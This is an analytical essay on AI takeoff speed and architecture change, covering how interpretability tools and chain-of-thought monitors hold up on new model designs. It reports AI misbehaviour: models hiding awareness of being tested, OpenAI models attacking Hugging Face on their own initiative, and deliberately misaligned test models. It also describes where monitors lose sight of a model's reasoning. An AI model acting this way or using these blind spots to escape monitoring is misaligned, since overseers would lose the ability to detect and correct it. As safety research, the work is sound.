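| 1.1 times | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 1.09 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 times | 1.33 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 times | 1.78 | 100 | 100 million |

The size of the gain from each new architecture matters as much as how often architectures change. A company that adopts a new architecture every year for a 10% gain each time makes less progress over eight years than one that waits eight years for a hundredfold gain.

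Effective compute already grows tenfold a year, so a tenfold architecture change every year would add almost one extra year of progress per year. It would add slightly less than a full year because past trends, including the computer-vision data behind r, already contain occasional architecture changes, and only the increase in μ counts. Going from one tenfold change every eight years to one a year would multiply the annual growth factor by 7.5, equivalent to about 0.9 years of recent progress. With twofold changes, the same increase in μ would add only about a quarter of a year. Frequent changes of ordinary size would therefore be a modest part of the explosion that Forethought describes. To add three years of progress per year, a company would need roughly three tenfold changes a year.

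A ceiling on efficiency would reduce these numbers further. With efficiency eleven orders of magnitude below the ceiling, changes that each raised it tenfold would reach the ceiling in eleven years at one a year and in less than three at four a year. More realistically, the gains would shrink as efficiency neared the ceiling. If each change closed one-eleventh of the remaining orders of magnitude, the first would still multiply efficiency by 10, but the tenth by only 2.7. Together, the ten changes would multiply efficiency by about 6 million instead of 10 billion.

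Testing and retraining limit how fast architectures can change, even if AI finds new designs much faster. Suppose an architecture change now takes eight years: seven to discover the design, and one to test it at scale, adapt the software and train the new model. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the cycle takes just under 13 months. Changes that each bring a tenfold gain would then yield an 8.6-fold gain per year, and even instant discovery would raise that only to tenfold. If the final year of work also shrank to three months, companies could make about three changes a year, for a yearly gain of more than 1,000-fold.

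Forethought also ran a version of its model in which the company trains each new generation from scratch and uses part of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. For example, a company with a design ten times as efficient could train for a third of the time and still use about three times as much effective compute. The main conclusions hold in this version. But training time probably delays architecture changes more than other software improvements, because a developer can apply a faster kernel or better instructions to a model it has already trained.

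New architectures could also speed up the research loop. If a design let a company run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, research would go twice as fast under the median settings, because 10^0.3 is about 2. But in the model, ideas also get harder to find as software improves, which divides the speed by 10^0.25, or about 1.8, and leaves a net gain of only 12%. That penalty makes sense for a field that keeps refining one design. A new architecture might open up many easy improvements that nobody has tried, and research could then keep most of the doubling. The effect of faster architecture changes on takeoff therefore depends on whether new designs make further improvements harder or easier to find.

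### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

These calculations treat a new architecture as a way to get more from the same kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, expects a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that this AI could go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding people in almost every field with very little additional research. His argument has four premises.

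1. A powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, because the human brain has one. People with the same basic brain design as their Stone Age ancestors invented agriculture, mathematics and spaceflight, and nobody gave them examples to imitate.
2. Large language models lack this algorithm. They get much of their ability by imitating what people have written, so superintelligence will come from another paradigm.
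3. The new paradigm will need little compute for training, because a brain learns a great deal from relatively little computation.
4. Once the new paradigm produces anything impressive, little work will remain. Byrnes guesses that it will take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from there to superintelligence, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario implies millions of person-years.

If all four are true, a small team could produce a superintelligence before most people had noticed the new approach. The argument applies equally whether people or AI discover the approach, so it doesn't require AI that improves itself. Automated research could lead to the discovery sooner if AI systems tested unfamiliar ways of learning.

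The claim about compute is defensible. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform Forethought's 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, which many start-ups could afford. However, matching the brain's efficiency wouldn't by itself be an enormous jump. Reducing 10²⁸ operations to 10²⁴ is a gain of four orders of magnitude, or four years of progress at the recent rate. If a fully automated researcher took only 10²⁶ operations to train, more than most Claude models released in 2026 used, the gap would be two years.

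The claim that language models lack the essential algorithm looks weaker than it did in 2025. The Chinese news outlet 虎嗅网 reported in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) that Anthropic mathematicians and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, with about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Imitation of existing proofs can't fully explain that. Byrnes could fairly reply that mathematics lets a model practise against a perfect checker, which most of life does not, but he would be conceding that language models can discover new things in at least one demanding field.

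Most of the suddenness comes from the fourth premise. Byrnes argues that imitation makes language models useful while they are still weak. A model that has only half learned to write code can still copy many human habits that work. An AI that has to work everything out for itself may do nothing of commercial interest until its learning algorithm is nearly right. By then, the developers are close to a system that can learn almost anything.

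### Christiano's reply and the historical record

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for gradual takeoff in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that because many people are trying to build useful AI, someone will probably build a very useful system before anyone builds an extremely useful one. The earlier system will change the economy and attract more investment, so the next one will be a smaller advance. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast, since it requires only that world output double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than 20 years.

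People who expect a sudden takeoff often point to the small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans, which had enormous consequences. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. AI companies, he argues, work directly on usefulness and would notice partial success. This argument is less convincing against Byrnes, who thinks the next paradigm's partial successes won't be useful enough to notice.

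The disagreement is partly about how technologies usually develop. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020). It measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 a year and then rose by 30 in one step, that would be a 15-year jump. Across several dozen technological trends, AI Impacts found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than a century, and 53 smaller or less certain cases.

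Large jumps therefore happen, but rarely. They are probably even less common than these figures suggest, since AI Impacts looked at many of the trends because someone suspected a jump. Nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive energy per kilogram, but the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. A better precedent for Byrnes is the superconductor that small university groups discovered in 1987, which was more than a century ahead of the trend in operating temperature. But such materials were brittle and hard to make into wire, so engineers needed decades to turn them into useful products. Software is much easier to copy, so a discovery in AI might spread faster.

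AI's own clearest break, AlexNet's win in the 2012 round of an annual image-recognition contest, was smaller. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.8% the year before, and AlexNet cut it to 15.3%, a little over four years of progress at that pace. AI Impacts found that this fell short of a ten-year discontinuity. Neural networks had looked unpromising to most vision researchers until shortly before they took over, as Byrnes would expect, but AlexNet still left years of further improvement to make, which supports the other side.

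Rapid progress also makes a discontinuity harder to achieve. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, an architecture that is 100 times as efficient is only two years ahead of the trend. For a ten-year discontinuity, it would have to be ten billion times as efficient.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that might show such a break. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), presents the company's record of pretraining loss. The paper argues that better prediction underlies most of AI's advances and that developers should use it to set shared safety limits.

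The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). If a model gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.2, their logarithms are −0.69 and −1.61, so the log-perplexity is 1.15. Lower scores are better. By 虎嗅网's account, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and original solutions to open mathematical problems began to arrive regularly at around 0.76. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that an unreleased model has reached 0.732.

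Most of the fall in loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. The fit leaves out the unreleased model.

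The break could partly reflect how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.80 to 0.89. Failing to correct for this would hide real progress between 2023 and 2025, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. It could therefore exaggerate the break but probably didn't create it.

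### Architecture, data or a backlog?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then caught up. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, though almost three years separate them, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In about March 2026, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It could then use its extra chips for a series of larger runs.

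This account makes the acceleration look less dramatic. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the unreleased model in November 2026, loss fell by 0.178, an average of 0.048 a year. That is about twice the pace METR found before the break and less than a third of the pace after it. The slow years and the fast months may be one period of fairly ordinary research whose results arrived late. But a backlog can't keep loss falling at the new rate for long, so data from 2027 should help test this account.

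Better data is another likely contributor. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of published model designs and training texts from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten easy benchmarks. Over those six years, improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient (about 51% a year), and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient (about 24% a year). All the designs were transformers, so the model gains came from changes to components and training settings. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less in large models, and that much architecture research helps by making larger runs possible, a benefit small experiments can't show.

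OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so a company could lower that figure by training on more or better code, without changing the architecture. Work on data also suits automated researchers, since they can train small models on different texts and compare the results. A rapid fall in loss could therefore be a sign of automation even if μ had stayed at zero.

The published architecture changes are too small to explain much of the fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76. Even if GPT-6 Astra uses looping, the estimated saving of at most 18% of training compute would make training at most 1.22 times as efficient. If loss on this text can't go below 0.5, and the part above this floor shrinks by 25% with every tenfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI would have needed a 31-fold increase. Nobody knows the true floor, and if it were 0.3, an eightfold increase would have been enough.

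A 31-fold increase could come from one remarkable architecture, from ten times the compute combined with data three times as good, or from fifteen separate improvements of about 26% each. The timing slightly favours several causes. A single switch would normally produce one large drop in loss and then a return to the old pace of improvement, but loss kept falling from GPT-5.3 through GPT-6.2 to the unreleased model. Still, an architecture with a steeper scaling curve would produce much the same pattern if OpenAI had scaled it up in stages.

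Automated research probably didn't start the acceleration, though it may have helped sustain it. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, all after the February break. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing more. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the gain came from larger runs. Outsiders would also need to know each model's architecture and data mixture, and to see the loss of old and new designs trained on identical text. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, but differences in tokenizers and test text make it hard to compare the two companies' figures. For now, the most likely explanation is a backlog combined with better data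 and many smaller gains, though a major unpublished change of architecture remains possible.

### From lower loss to faster takeoff

A sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold acceleration in AI's abilities, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Two broad capability indices don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss data, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this mismatch, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

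Epoch AI found that three of the four capability measures it examined sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that each leading company has had just one such speedup, with OpenAI's progress roughly doubling in speed in the second half of 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later, AI assistance explains less of Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR's assessment suggests. It would also mean that a change in training can double the pace of progress without a change in architecture.

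On the whole, 2026 looks more like Christiano's picture than Byrnes's. A very large company made the gains over several generations of models, and each generation was useful enough to sell. But this is weak evidence against Byrnes, whose prediction concerns a kind of AI that nobody has yet demonstrated. OpenAI's measure might not register that kind of AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it becomes unclear how to apply a loss limit if a company starts training for something other than predicting the next token.

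Larsen and colleagues also describe how progress could become jumpier without any single great discovery. If companies agreed to limit pretraining loss but kept improving their algorithms, they would accumulate unused advances. A company that then broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Architectural lock-in could have the same effect. Suppose automated researchers find five designs whose gains combine, each doubling efficiency, while the company's chips and software keep it on the old design. When the company replaces its chips, it could adopt all five in a single training run and become 32 times as efficient. People outside the company would see a sudden jump, even though its own researchers would have seen the gains coming one by one.

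## How long interpretability tools last when architectures change

If a company adopted several new designs in one training run, its safety researchers would have to work with an unfamiliar kind of model. They developed most of their interpretability tools, which read or change a model's internal representations, on transformers. Whether a tool still works on a new architecture depends on which parts of the old one it relied on.

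### What each tool depends on

Some tools depend on one model's weights. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, for example to distinguish true statements from false ones. A sparse autoencoder splits a vector x into features that people can hopefully recognise, such as "French text" or "closing bracket". It computes a long list of feature strengths, h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W₂h + b₂. Training minimises

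‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term in the autoencoder's training loss keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. A new model usually represents things along different directions, even with the same architecture, so researchers normally train new probes and autoencoders for it.

Analysis of attention heads works only on models that have attention layers. Each of these layers contains several heads, which calculate attention separately. Researchers can check which tokens a head attends to, then switch the head off and see what the model can no longer do.

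Lenses and steering vectors need only a shared running vector that each layer reads and adds to. To make a steering vector, researchers average the internal vectors from examples where the model shows some behaviour, such as making up facts, and subtract the average from examples where it doesn't. Adding the result to the running vector should make the behaviour more likely. The logit lens applies the model's final prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer, to estimate roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a small trained correction to the vector. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes at one layer affect what comes later, averaged over many positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that still needs only one linear map per layer.

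Researchers can also study a model's behaviour without looking at its internals, by sending prompts and examining the answers. This works for any model that reads and writes text, but it can miss anything that doesn't appear in the answers.

| The tool depends on | Example | New model, same architecture | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's weights | Probe, sparse autoencoder | Train again | Train again, if the model has suitable vectors |
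| An architectural part | Analysis of attention heads | Repeat the analysis | Useless if the part is gone |
| A common interface | Lens, steering vector | Recalculate | Recalculate, if layers still share a running vector |
| Behaviour alone | Tests with prompts | Run again | Run again |

The categories overlap, because a trained probe depends on one model's weights while the recipe for training it depends only on the interface. Trained tools stop working with almost every new model. A change of architecture does more damage if the recipe stops working too.

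### Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three interpretability methods on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs without full attention. For steering, they compared a 2.8-billion-weight Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of about 3 billion weights trained on the same text, and they compared a 7-billion-weight RWKV model with a Llama 2 transformer of the same size.

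Steering worked on both recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, but usually a little less strongly than on transformers. Across seven behaviours, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer. It had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 but more consistently. Researchers can also steer recurrent models through their fixed-size state, which transformers lack. Paulo and colleagues subtracted the state produced by "Write in English" from the state produced by "Use French" and added half the difference to RWKV's state. The model then wrote a story in French about a dog.

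The tuned lens transferred well. As in transformers, its predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than the logit lens's at every layer. The logit lens gave odd results in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the input tokens. This happened because Mamba, unlike the other models in the comparison, uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, not because it is recurrent. A small design choice can therefore distort the results of a tool that still works without attention.

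Paulo and colleagues tested probes on models fine-tuned to answer wrongly if a prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly if it mentioned "Alice". They trained the probes on easy Alice questions, then checked whether the probes could recover the right answer on hard Bob questions, where the model gave a wrong one. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 11 tasks, six kinds of probe scored 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM. The probes had the same weaknesses in both models, scoring close to chance on squaring and modular addition. A detector meant to flag the Bob questions as unusual scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

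These results are encouraging for probes, lenses and steering, at least in small models. Paulo and colleagues did not try to trace circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a particular calculation.

### The same features, in slightly different places

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) studied both features and circuits in two small models trained on the same text, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of each model. For each Pythia feature, they then searched for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

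| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from autoencoders retrained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Features of another Pythia model, trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining Pythia from a new random seed lowered the correlation by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.02. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to appear around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity, which suggests that a method based on neurons would have transferred badly.

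The averages somewhat overstate the similarity, because the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. But complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the change of architecture is probably not the main cause of their lower correlations.

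The team then studied induction, a simple form of learning from context. If a text contains "Marie Curie won" and later "Marie", a model should predict "Curie". If each word is one token, one attention head in a transformer records at "Curie" that the previous token was "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, a second head finds the position with that record and copies "Curie".

Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues replaced internal values along one path at a time with values from an altered text and watched how the prediction changed. They found that a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, combines "Marie" and "Curie" and writes the pair into the state at "won", one token later than expected. They call this the "Off-by-One" pattern and don't know why it occurs. The state in layer 17 affected the prediction most. The algorithm is essentially the same as a transformer's,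 but someone who looked for the pair at "Curie", where a transformer stores it, would have found nothing important there.

### Hybrids divide the work

Hybrids are harder to study because they use two kinds of memory at once. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two hybrids some context, then deleted one kind of memory before asking a question. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Falcon-H1-3B, which uses Mamba.

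The models kept 64% to 98% of their usual accuracy at recalling exact items when they had only the attention layers' keys and values, but recalled none of them when they had only the recurrent state. When given an instruction such as "Answer only in French", they kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy with only the recurrent state, but used the right language about 1% of the time with only the keys and values. In one case, a model with only the keys and values could say that the requested language was French, yet it answered a greeting in English.

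Deleting half of a model's memory is unnatural and might itself cause failures, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another, keeping both halves intact. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second.

A researcher who used a transformer tool on a hybrid model and examined only the attention heads would find the instruction stored there and might reasonably conclude that those heads control the language of the answer. That conclusion would be wrong, even though the tool had worked as intended.

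Analyzing attention heads still helps explain how hybrid models recall facts. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) finds that hybrids retrieve facts almost perfectly with as few as 15% of their attention heads, and attributes none of the retrieval to the state-space layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) argues, however, that linear-attention layers build the query that the attention layers then use to look up the fact. If so, studying the heads alone would show where the model finds a fact but not how it forms the query.

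### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in the gaps over many steps, in any order, while an ordinary model writes from left to right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and had to change the usual method. They had to decide whether to train on masked or visible positions, and they had to apply steering at each of 30 steps, whereas an ordinary model needs a single pass.

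With those changes, the autoencoders produced recognisable features. The team scored steering by how much it strengthened the intended concept, adjusted for fluency. At the deepest of six tested layers, Dream scored up to 0.38 and the comparable transformer, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored −0.02. At one middle layer, Qwen scored 0.14 and Dream 0.11. Dream's advantage may come partly from having another chance at each step to push the text in the intended direction.

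The experiments also suggest that a trained tool sometimes still works after the model's weights change. Autoencoders trained on the original Dream worked almost as well on a version fine-tuned to follow instructions as autoencoders trained on that version did, except at the deepest layer.

### Reading a looped model after each pass

A looped transformer seems easy to inspect because researchers can read its state at the end of each loop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) applies the same prediction head after every loop, which gives a full set of next-token probabilities each time.

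The logit lens and probes often give readings that make sense in looped models. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) applied both throughout four looped models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They found that each loop often goes through stages similar to those of an ordinary transformer, where the early layers tend to mix information between tokens and the late ones refine the prediction. In three of the four models, the state also settled into a repeating cycle, so an extra loop changed little. In the fourth, Ouro, the state kept drifting.

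Huginn did settle, but its stages didn't resemble those of any known ordinary transformer. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to the model rescaling the running vector at every layer, which suppresses the very large values that normally mark the stages. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues had already found little sign of readable step-by-step reasoning inside Huginn, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

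The same layer can do different things on different loops. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), the main network's weights stay fixed, but a small trained layer changes the state between loops to select which operation the network carries out next. Knowing what a layer does on its first pass is therefore not enough to predict what it does on later ones.

The best depth at which to read a model also changes with its architecture. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) fits a separate lens at each depth and measures how much stored information that lens can read. When models had to memorise 20,000 entries, the readable information reached half its final amount 65% of the way through ordinary models, and by the end of the first loop, or 25% of the way through, in models with four loops. With 100,000 entries, the figures were 92% and 65%. Developers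 have some control over this depth. In all eight configurations tested, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop when the model was trained to give good answers after every loop, with a separate readout for each.

### Universality or new mechanisms?

According to the universality hypothesis, different networks learn similar features and circuits when they do similar tasks. If it is correct, much of what researchers have learned from transformers is about how any good model processes language, and should still apply if other architectures replace transformers.

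The evidence for shared features is fairly strong, plausibly because two models that predict the same text well both need to track its grammar, its subject and the people it mentions. Even models that reason in internal vectors instead of words may reason in familiar ways. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that, where a model needed its internal reasoning steps to get the right answer, researchers could recover the expected reasoning in up to 65% to 93% of correct cases. However, the models often reached the same answers without those steps. Researchers could also find a verified explanation for only a minority of wrong answers, and wrong answers are often the ones an overseer most wants to understand.

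The case that new architectures bring new mechanisms is stronger for where models keep information and how they use it. Mamba stores a pair of words one position late, and hybrid models divide recall and instructions between two memories. So when the architecture changes, researchers will probably still have a decent idea of what to look for, but a much poorer idea of where to find it. Probes should hold up better than circuit diagrams, because a probe only has to detect that information is present.

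The tests of universality so far have also been fairly easy. Most of the models tested learned mainly by predicting human text and pass a running vector from layer to layer. An AI that learned mostly from its own experience, like the one Byrnes expects, would be less likely to develop the same features. Wang, Ge and colleagues compared models thousands of times smaller than the largest hybrids. They found the best matches for simple features, and a feature representing an intention to deceive is presumably complex.

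A tool that keeps producing plausible results after they no longer describe what drives the model is worse than one that stops working, because the failure is harder to notice. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that misleading interpretations could cause overseers to monitor the wrong features, and recommends causal tests before anyone treats a pattern as an explanation. The hybrid experiments support this advice, because only deleting or swapping the memories revealed which one controlled the language.

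### The half-life of a tool

Suppose that major architecture changes arrive at random at an average rate of μ per year, and that each recipe has a probability q of still working after a change, once researchers have refitted it to the new model. A recipe then fails at an average rate of μ(1 − q) per year, and the share still working after t years is e^(−μ(1−q)t). Half are gone after

ln 2 / (μ(1 − q)) years.

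If q is 0.5, the half-life of interpretability tools is 11 years when architectures change once every eight years, but only 1.4 years when they change every year.

| Probability of surviving a change (q) | Half-life with one change every eight years | Half-life with one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 0.5 | 11 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.9 | 55 years | 6.9 years |

Nobody has measured q across many tools and architectures. Experiments with Mamba and RWKV suggest that q is high for probes and lenses as long as the new design keeps a running vector. For tools that analyze attention heads, q is near zero if the new design drops attention and much higher if it is a hybrid that keeps some. Because q varies this much, the single value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

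An average can also hide the risk of losing every tool at once, because tools that share an interface tend to fail together. If ten tools each had an independent 50% chance of surviving a change, the chance of losing all ten would be about 0.1%. If all ten relied on the running vector and the change had a 50% chance of removing it, that chance would be 50%. A safety team therefore has good reason to keep some tools that don't rely on the running vector, even if they are less informative.

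Recipes that survive still take time to refit. If refitting takes R years after every change, and a change that arrives during the work doesn't prolong it, a tool is out of use for a share

μR / (1 + μR)

of the time. With R at six months, that is 6% with one change every eight years and 33% with one a year. On a strict annual schedule, it would be half the time, because the tool would be missing for the first six months of each year. Those six months matter a great deal, since companies decide whether to release a model soon after training it.

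Faster refitting would solve much of this problem. If AI agents cut the work to two weeks and the architecture changed once a year, a tool would be out of use only about 4% of the time. But the half-life would remain 1.4 years, because faster refitting doesn't fix a recipe that no longer works. To keep up, researchers would have to invent replacements faster or choose recipes with a higher q.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

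Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved towards tools that are easier to refit, though mainly for other reasons. It used to concentrate on explaining networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

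A complete explanation has proved difficult, and Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate cases where its models misbehave. The company is also concerned that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

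An 18-month horizon makes sense if architectures may soon change every year. At a half-life of 1.4 years, a recipe has slightly less than an even chance of lasting 18 months, so a five-year project to map one design in detail would be a poor bet. If architectures keep changing about once every eight years, the same project looks much better, and the shift to shorter projects could leave basic questions unanswered. Lindsey doesn't give architectural change as a reason for the shift.

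Translating a model's internal activity into text is one of the more successful approaches. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an internal vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

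Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or even readable.

### Which tools could AI refit?

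Agents are good at research when a computer can score the result, and several interpretability tools can be scored this way. An agent could train a tuned lens on a new model by comparing the lens's predictions with the model's final ones. It could train a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder by measuring how well each rebuilds the original vectors. It could reuse the old examples and labels for steering vectors and probes. It could also try the options that came up in *DLM-Scope*, such as training on masked or visible positions, and keep whichever worked better.

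Head analysis would be harder to automate. If a new design replaces attention, someone has to work out what the replacement does before building a tool around it, and agents have done much worse at open-ended questions like this. They could still help with the routine parts. Finding the Off-by-One pattern took many similar experiments in which researchers altered one layer or position at a time, and an agent could run thousands of those.

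A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a tool is useful for safety. Researchers could test a refitted tool by training the new model to hide something and seeing whether the tool reveals it, as Paulo and colleagues did with Alice and Bob. Anthropic has automated this kind of test by having agents investigate a model that researchers deliberately misaligned. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with the baseline tools. These tests are easy to repeat for each new architecture, but a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops on its own.

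An agent may also refit a tool successfully to the wrong part of the model. Suppose it moves a natural language autoencoder from a transformer to a hybrid and trains it on the running vector, as before. The autoencoder could get an excellent reconstruction score and still miss an instruction stored in the recurrent state that had not yet affected the running vector. To reduce this risk, researchers could have agents delete and swap each kind of memory in a new model before deciding which vectors the tools should read.

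## Monitoring written reasoning when the architecture changes

Overseers can learn a lot about a model without reading its internal vectors if the model writes out its reasoning. A chain of thought is the text a model writes to itself while working towards an answer, and a monitor, often another AI model, can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it, is how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

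OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Chains of thought also help after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, 2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

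Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), that this kind of evidence may be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions, including the choice of architecture, would affect it.

### Why transformers have to write things down

When a transformer produces a token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can't return to an early layer while the model is working on the same token. The model first has to write a token, which then enters at the first layer on the next pass.

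Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each of which needs the result of the last, and a model can do three steps per token. It needs four passes, so it has to write down three intermediate results before the answer. A model that can do five steps per token has to write down only one, and a model that can do ten can answer straight away. Doing more calculations in parallel wouldn't reduce the number of intermediate results, because the steps have to be done in order.

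This argument applies only to long reasoning. Any transformer can carry out a short chain of steps without writing them down, and a model that has to write some of its reasoning can still leave out things an overseer would like to know.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified the argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They measure opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as a written token.

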